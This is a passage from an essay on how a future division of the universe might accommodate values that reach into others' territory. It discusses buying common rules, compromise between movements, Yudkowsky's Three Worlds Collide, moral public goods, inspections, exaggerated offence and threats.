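Wealth may also make people more like the galaxy collector, who is greedy for territory but not nosy. Forethought's other examples include someone who thinks 2,000 years of bliss is twice as good as 1,000, someone who wants as many blissful copies of himself as possible, and someone who wants ever more shrines to his own image. With a tenth of the universe, each of them gets only a tenth of what he could have had with all of it, and a law against cruelty elsewhere would not benefit him.

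Reflection is more likely to make people care about what happens everywhere. *Stratified Utopia* suggests that someone who learns to see the world in terms of fundamental physics may find nothing special about "here" and "now". People who spend time with artificial minds may start to care about them, wherever they are. Competition could have a similar effect without changing anyone's mind, if groups that plan for the distant future gradually outgrow those that don't.

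Other factors work in the opposite direction. However long they reflect, people who care about holy places such as Jerusalem or Mecca will still want those particular places, and territory in another galaxy won't replace them. Someone devoted to her family may refuse any course of reflection that might weaken her devotion. People could also fix their values, or divide the cosmos, before they have had time to reflect.

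Reflection would not necessarily make people's values converge. Forethought compares moral views to walkers who set off from the same spot. Whichever way they go, they are still close together after ten metres, but they may be very far apart after a hundred miles. If reflection leaves people with different values about what happens across the whole universe, dividing it becomes much less satisfying, because each party will see the others' galaxies as wasted or worse.

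Forethought roughly guesses that altruists of the relevant kind will be about ten times as common among people with linear values, who always want more, as in the whole population. If one person in a hundred is such an altruist, altruists will make up about a tenth of the people with linear values. Suppose everyone else sells their claims to distant galaxies, and the people with linear values divide those galaxies equally. The altruists would then own about a tenth of the galaxies. If they all agreed on what to do with their share, they would be in the position of the linear party in the table, but they may not agree.

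A division could be easiest to arrange while most people still care little about distant galaxies, but they may regret it if they later come to care more. Suppose a woman with everyday values accepts everything nearby and gives up everything distant. By the scores in *Stratified Utopia*, she has 100 out of 101. After centuries of reflection, she comes to value distant resources a hundred times as much as nearby ones. Her territory hasn't changed, but it is now worth 1 out of 101 to her, and she may start looking for a way to break the agreement.

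## What arrangements can satisfy values that reach into others' territory?

More territory does little for someone who objects to what happens in everyone else's. She may do better with *common rules*, which bind every owner on a few matters and leave them free on the rest. The other owners may have no reason of their own to accept such rules, but she might offer them something they want more than the freedom they would give up. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought suggests that even if most future people care little about the welfare of digital minds, a minority that cares could bargain for much better treatment of them, provided the improvement takes few resources.

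### Buying a rule

Suppose there are 100 galaxies. A woman who wants as little suffering as possible owns 10 and keeps them empty. Other people own the remaining 90 and care only about their own projects there. Each galaxy they use is worth 1 unit to its owner and contains 1 unit of suffering as a by-product. She offers to give them her galaxies if they accept a rule that removes 99% of the suffering but makes every galaxy worth 1% less to its owner.

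| Arrangement | Value to the other owners | Total suffering |
|---|---|---|
| Division alone | 90 | 90 |
| Common rule, in exchange for all 10 of her galaxies | 99 | 1 |
| Common rule, in exchange for one of her galaxies | 90.09 | 0.91 |

If she gives up all 10, the others gain 9 and suffering almost disappears. She ends up with no territory but is far better off by her own standard than when she had a tenth of everything.

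She could also give up much less. The rule lowers the total value of the others' 90 galaxies by 0.9 of a galaxy, so one extra galaxy would make up for it. Giving them all 10 of her galaxies would compensate them for a rule that removed up to 10% of each galaxy's value. In this example, she can compensate the others for any rule that removes a smaller fraction of each galaxy's value than the fraction of the territory she owns. Someone with a thousandth of the territory could only compensate them for rules that removed less than a thousandth of each galaxy's value.

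Keeping nine galaxies empty prevents only 0.09 more units of suffering, so she might give them up to make the deal more attractive. But once she has handed over everything, she has nothing left to offer if the others decide to repeal the rule. It would be safer to keep some galaxies, or to hand them over gradually as long as the others comply.

She doesn't need every owner to agree, because each one who signs reduces suffering by 0.99 whatever the rest do. Someone who wants no suffering anywhere has a much weaker bargaining position. A rule that removes 99% of the suffering is worthless to her, and even with a perfect rule she gets nothing until the last owner signs. That owner can demand nearly everything she has left, and because every owner would like to be last, they may never agree.

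The trade no longer works if the owners value the suffering itself, rather than causing it as a by-product. They might run blood sports, for example, or regard the pain as holy. Removing 99% of the suffering now removes 99% of each galaxy's value to its owner. The trade for all 10 galaxies would leave the others with 1 instead of 90, so they would refuse. A weaker rule that removes a tenth of the suffering from each of 100 galaxies would leave the others with 90 and total suffering at 90, the same as before. Whatever she offers, the value to the others equals the amount of suffering, so one side can gain only what the other loses.

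### Compromise instead of a fight

Most real disputes fall between these two cases, because people value some parts of a practice more than others. In Tomasik's example, two movements compete to control the future. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them. Animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering drastically, even if this means eliminating most wild habitats. Each side has a 50% chance of winning and values winning at 100 and losing at 0, so fighting has an expected value of 50 for each.

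Suppose the welfarists offer to remove only 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that the larger animals don't depend on. They would keep some of every species and add lifelike robots and simulated wildlife that feel no pain. If the ecologists consider this outcome 60% as good as victory, both sides get 60 for certain.

The extra value comes from the choice of animals. If the ecologists cared equally about every animal and did not value substitutes, removing 60% would leave them with 40, and they would rather fight. Tomasik mentions that the philosopher Daniel Dennett was glad to know there were predators in his woods even if he never saw them, and would have been less satisfied with "robot beasties". An ecologist who felt that way about everything in the offer might reject it.

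The deal also depends on how strong each side thinks it is. If the ecologists had an 80% chance of winning, they would expect 80 from a fight and refuse 60. Tomasik accepts that compromises reflect power, whether or not that is fair. Overconfidence on both sides is also enough to prevent a deal. If each believes it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 70 and refuses 60, although they can't both be right. A movement that expects to grow also has reason to wait, and Tomasik says he wouldn't settle early for small concessions on wild animals.

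People with some value systems would rather gamble for all the matter than split it, even when they know the odds. Suppose someone thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. With all the matter, M, she could build a brain worth M², so a half chance of getting it all is worth M²/2 to her. Half the matter for certain is worth only (M/2)², or M²/4. Tomasik thinks such values are rare.

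Sacred values are a more familiar obstacle. Tomasik reports that offering people money to compromise on a sacred value can make them less willing to do so, but that they are more willing to give up something sacred in return for something else sacred. So two religions might reach a deal more easily if each gave up a rite the other found abhorrent than if either offered the other galaxies in exchange for restraint.

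### Three Worlds Collide

Eliezer Yudkowsky's story *Three Worlds Collide* (2009) describes a meeting between three species, each of which finds another's way of life intolerable. A human ship encounters aliens whom the crew call Babyeaters. A Babyeater parent may have a hundred children, and the adults eat nearly all of them. The children are old enough to talk, and they scream as they die. The first part, *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, makes clear that the Babyeaters value this practice for its own sake. They could have altered themselves to have fewer children but chose not to. Their word for "good" literally means eating children, they treat merciful parents as traitors, and some of their fiction describes species that spare their young as monsters to exterminate.

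A third species, the Superhappies, has eliminated its own pain and can't bear that humans let their children feel it. The Superhappies are more powerful than the other two species and propose a compromise in which all three change. All The Tropes' *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis* quotes their suggestion that the Babyeaters eat their children before the children become conscious. The children could still run away and scream by instinct. Humans would give up pain and start eating unconscious young of their own, and the Superhappies would adopt some of the other species' values in return.

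This offer resembles the welfarists' offer of robot wildlife, since it preserves what an observer would see and removes the suffering. But the Babyeaters prize the sacrifice parents make when they overcome their love for a child, and they may see no sacrifice in eating something that was never conscious. When they refuse, the Superhappies destroy the Babyeaters' ship and prepare to change the species by force. The Superhappies think their offer was fair because they had agreed to change too, but by Babyeater standards it would have been worse than no agreement.

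Yudkowsky wrote two endings. In one, humanity accepts the bargain. In the other, the crew blows up a star to cut the only route between the aliens and the human worlds, with time to evacuate only a fraction of the fifteen billion people who live near it. This division keeps the Superhappies from changing humanity, but they still know that human children suffer. The humans get more of what they want, because the Superhappies can still reach the Babyeaters and end the practice that horrified the crew.

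All The Tropes reports that many readers prefer the ending in which humanity accepts the Superhappies' bargain. It points out that the Superhappies have friends, make new things and explore, so a life without pain needn't be empty. If humans came to agree with this on reflection, they might find they had more to gain from the bargain than the crew thought. But they would have to reach that view themselves. The prospect of being pleased with the bargain after the Superhappies had altered them is a poor reason to accept it, since the Superhappies could presumably make them pleased with anything.

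### Things that everyone wants a little

Common rules can also require people to contribute to something they all value. For example, the million owners who fill their galaxies with copies of themselves would each be a thousand times better off if they all switched to a shared good that each values a little. Forethought calls such goods *moral public goods*. Many people want them to exist for moral reasons, and once they exist, nobody can be excluded from the benefit. Forethought traces the idea to the economist Milton Friedman, who wrote in 1962 that the sight of poverty distressed him and that he benefited equally from its relief, whoever paid for it. People might therefore be willing to give only if everyone else did.

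These preferences are nosy but benign, and division leaves them unsatisfied because nobody has enough reason to act on them alone.

A moral public good can produce much larger gains than an ordinary trade between two value systems. Suppose one party values pleasure, another values freedom, and each owns a galaxy. The best trade would make both galaxies almost perfect by both standards, which roughly doubles what each party had. To gain a hundredfold through such trade, a hundred parties would need to find one use of resources that was nearly ideal for all of them, whereas with a moral public good they only need to share one modest preference.

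Forethought works through an example in which ten billion people have $10,000 each. They want basic comforts, copies of themselves and a shared good. The figures imply that each person's score is

√x + 0.025y + 0.000000000005g,

where x is what she spends on comforts, y is what she spends on copies, and g is what everyone together spends on the shared good.

| | Comforts | Copies | Shared good | Each person's score |
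|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each decides alone | $400 | $9,600 | $0 | 260 |
| All act together | $100 | $0 | $9,900 | 505 |

One person's dollar spent on the shared good adds almost nothing to anyone's score. But if everyone spends a dollar on it, each person's score rises by 0.05, twice as much as if she had spent her dollar on copies. The agreement is worth joining only if it has more than five billion members, because with fewer, spending a dollar each on the shared good raises members' scores less than spending it on copies.

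### Why people may not pay

Everyone in this example would prefer to break the agreement while the others keep it. If one person keeps her $10,000 while the others contribute, she scores about 755, with 260 from her own spending and 495 from theirs. Among the million galaxy owners, someone who breaks the agreement gets 1,000,999 instead of 1,000,000. The gain is only a tenth of a percent, but every owner has the same temptation.

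Governments usually solve this problem by taxing people. The drawback is that they also tax people who don't want the good, while minorities may get nothing for the goods they would like to see funded. Social pressure can work in a group of hundreds or thousands, but Forethought doubts that it would work among billions, and it may push people towards an arbitrary goal instead of one they share. Voluntary contracts would avoid both problems. Forethought at first expected superintelligent advisers to make such contracts easy, but found that free-riding was surprisingly hard to prevent. (Evidential cooperation would remove the temptation among people who accept its reasoning.)

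Forethought concludes that moral public goods are best provided if many people share power and a government can tax them to fund the goods they vote for. Millions of fully independent territories would be one of the worst arrangements, because nobody could make the owners contribute. This is an argument for adding common institutions to a division of territory even if no party objects to anything another does.

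The argument fails for some preferences. A woman might always spend 5% of her income on shared goods, however much the money achieves. An agreement that made each of her dollars a billion times as effective wouldn't increase her contribution. Forethought thinks this describes people today fairly well, since they rarely give a much larger share of their income after learning that some charities are far more effective than others.

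Sharing power widely can reduce the resources devoted to the shared good. Suppose everyone wants one galaxy for private use and has no private use for a second, but values that first galaxy more than a million galaxies devoted to the shared good. A single ruler of a million galaxies would keep one and devote 999,999 to the shared good. A million owners with one galaxy each would use them all privately, and none would agree to give theirs up for the shared good, even if all the others did the same. With other kinds of diminishing returns, a million people who coordinate devote more to the shared good than a single ruler would, so the result depends on exactly how quickly people lose interest in private goods as they get more of them.

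People may also prefer to coordinate with those who resemble them. In another of Forethought's examples, a nationalist values a dollar spent on himself at 1, a dollar spent on his nation at 0.01, and a dollar spent on what all humanity values at 0.0001. Coordinating with a billion fellow nationalists on the national project is then worth ten times as much to him as coordinating with all ten billion people on what humanity values. People could end up in a few large blocs, whose members are generous to each other and indifferent to everyone else.

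Better coordination strengthens hostile nosy preferences as well as benign ones, because something that one group values collectively may harm others. Forethought mentions that people might coordinate to punish wrongdoers excessively. Similarly, the majority in Sen's first example, who wanted a man to sleep on his back, could jointly fund inspectors to check that he did, although none of them would have paid for this alone. Forethought doesn't expect such harms to outweigh the benefits of coordination, because most people's values aren't directly opposed, but a small minority with an unpopular custom could still end up worse off.

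### Letting inspectors in

Dividing territory requires guarding the borders, but enforcing a rule against suffering also requires inspecting what happens inside them. In the example of the 100 galaxies, an owner who secretly ignores the rule gains 0.01, so without inspections every owner may ignore it. The woman who gave up her 10 galaxies would then face 100 units of suffering instead of the original 90.

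Random inspections could prevent this. If inspectors visit one galaxy in ten, a fine worth more than a tenth of a galaxy makes cheating unprofitable. If they visit only one in a thousand, the fine has to be worth more than ten galaxies, which an owner with one galaxy can't pay. The other owners gain 9 from the trade, so they will reject it if they lose more than 0.09 per galaxy from the inspections. A community that values being left alone could easily lose more than that, since privacy may have been its main reason for wanting a territory.

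How much checking is necessary depends on the objector's values. The woman who wants as little suffering as possible can tolerate a lot of cheating. Even if the owners of 89 galaxies ignored the rule, total suffering would be 89.11, slightly less than under division alone. For someone who wants no suffering anywhere, one undetected cheat makes the treaty worthless, so she has reason to demand inspections that others would find unbearable.

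A less intrusive arrangement is to make owners ask permission. Tomasik imagines a company that trains robots by a very effective method that makes them suffer. After a long political fight, the two sides agree that the company may use the method only when it can show an ethics committee a clear need. The committee doesn't have to watch everything the company does, but it has to rely on the company's account of its needs. Somebody also still has to check that the company isn't using the method without asking.

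Distance makes such arrangements harder. Tomasik considers a congress at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies 110 million light-years across. Representatives from the edge would take 55 million years to arrive, and the congress's decisions would take as long to get back. News of a violation would travel just as slowly. The parties would therefore have to agree on rules before they spread out, and find some way to make them self-enforcing locally.

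### Rewarding offence

Once people can win concessions by objecting to their neighbours' conduct, they have reason to object more. Suppose a custom benefits its followers by 5 units and harms a neighbour by 2. If a court bans any custom that harms others more than it benefits its followers, the neighbour has reason to claim a harm of 6. If the followers may continue but must compensate her, she has reason to claim anything up to 5. If she must pay them to stop, she has no reason to exaggerate, but the followers do, and might claim that the custom is worth 20 to them.

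When many objectors have to share the cost, each is tempted to understate how much she minds and leave the others to pay. Someone who calls a custom unbearable when she wants a ban might therefore claim not to mind it when asked to contribute.

People can cultivate real feelings, so better lie detectors wouldn't solve the problem. A community that receives a galaxy whenever its members are sufficiently distressed has reason to raise children who are easily distressed, and within a generation everyone's distress would be real. Forethought notes the opposite danger for moral public goods. People with advanced technology might alter themselves so that they no longer valued the good and had no reason to pay for it. People could presumably use the same technology to intensify an aversion for which they were compensated.

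One safeguard against insincere objections is to make objectors give something up. A woman who hands over 10 galaxies to reduce suffering shows she is sincere. But objectors who have no galaxies to give may be equally sincere, and it seems wrong for creatures to suffer because the only people who care about them are poor.

Common rules could instead depend on what happens to the victims. If a court asks how much pain a practice causes animals, nobody gains by becoming more upset about it, because spectators' feelings don't affect the answer. Owners would still have reason to hide the pain, and experts could disagree about which creatures feel any. This approach also gives nothing to people who object to private acts without victims. That may be an advantage, since offence at such acts could be the easiest kind for a community to manufacture.

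### Threats

If someone cares only about her own territory, a secure border protects her from most threats, because nothing a neighbour does at home can make her life worse. Someone who cares what happens everywhere is more exposed, because a neighbour can threaten to do things she objects to within his own territory, where the division leaves him free to do them. In Forethought's example, Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't, so she can threaten to mistreat animals unless he gives her resources. Whether or not Bob gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never been involved.

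A threat can look like a trade. When the woman with 10 galaxies trades with her neighbours to reduce suffering, they give up something they were already doing for their own reasons. If a neighbour plans to cause suffering only so that she will offer him something to stop, he is extorting her. She might be willing to trade but refuse extortion on principle. However, she can't easily tell them apart, because an extortionist can claim that he had always wanted to cause the suffering.

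People who coordinate around a shared value may also become easier to threaten, because the same act would upset all of them. Forethought expects that they would still gain overall from coordinating, but worries about people whose main concern is to prevent bad things, because they bear more of the risk from threats and get less of the benefit from shared projects. People with good values may be at a further disadvantage if they are unwilling to make threats, since they could lose resources to threats without ever gaining any from them.

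Honest owners would lose very little under a common rule against extortion. Even so, Forethought isn't sure that every party would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would last. Parties who expect to profit from threats have a reason not to sign, and judges would have to decide what an owner would have done if nobody had been willing to pay him. A ban on the harmful act avoids that question. Under an enforced ban on mistreating animals for any reason, Alice couldn't use mistreatment to threaten Bob. A ban is much less attractive when the act is worship of a rival god, because it would take away what innocent owners value most.

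Another possibility is to design the bargain so that no one gains by making threats. A forum post, *Combining individual preference utility functions*, proposes scaling each party's preferences by how much that party would have at stake if a randomly chosen party could dictate the outcome. A dictator would never choose an outcome that was worse for everyone, including herself, than another option, so adding such an outcome to the list of options shouldn't change what anyone gets. If mistreating animals is a nuisance to Alice and a horror to Bob, she gains nothing by threatening to do it. The protection disappears if she would enjoy it, because the outcome is then no longer worse for everyone, and she may be the one chosen to dictate.
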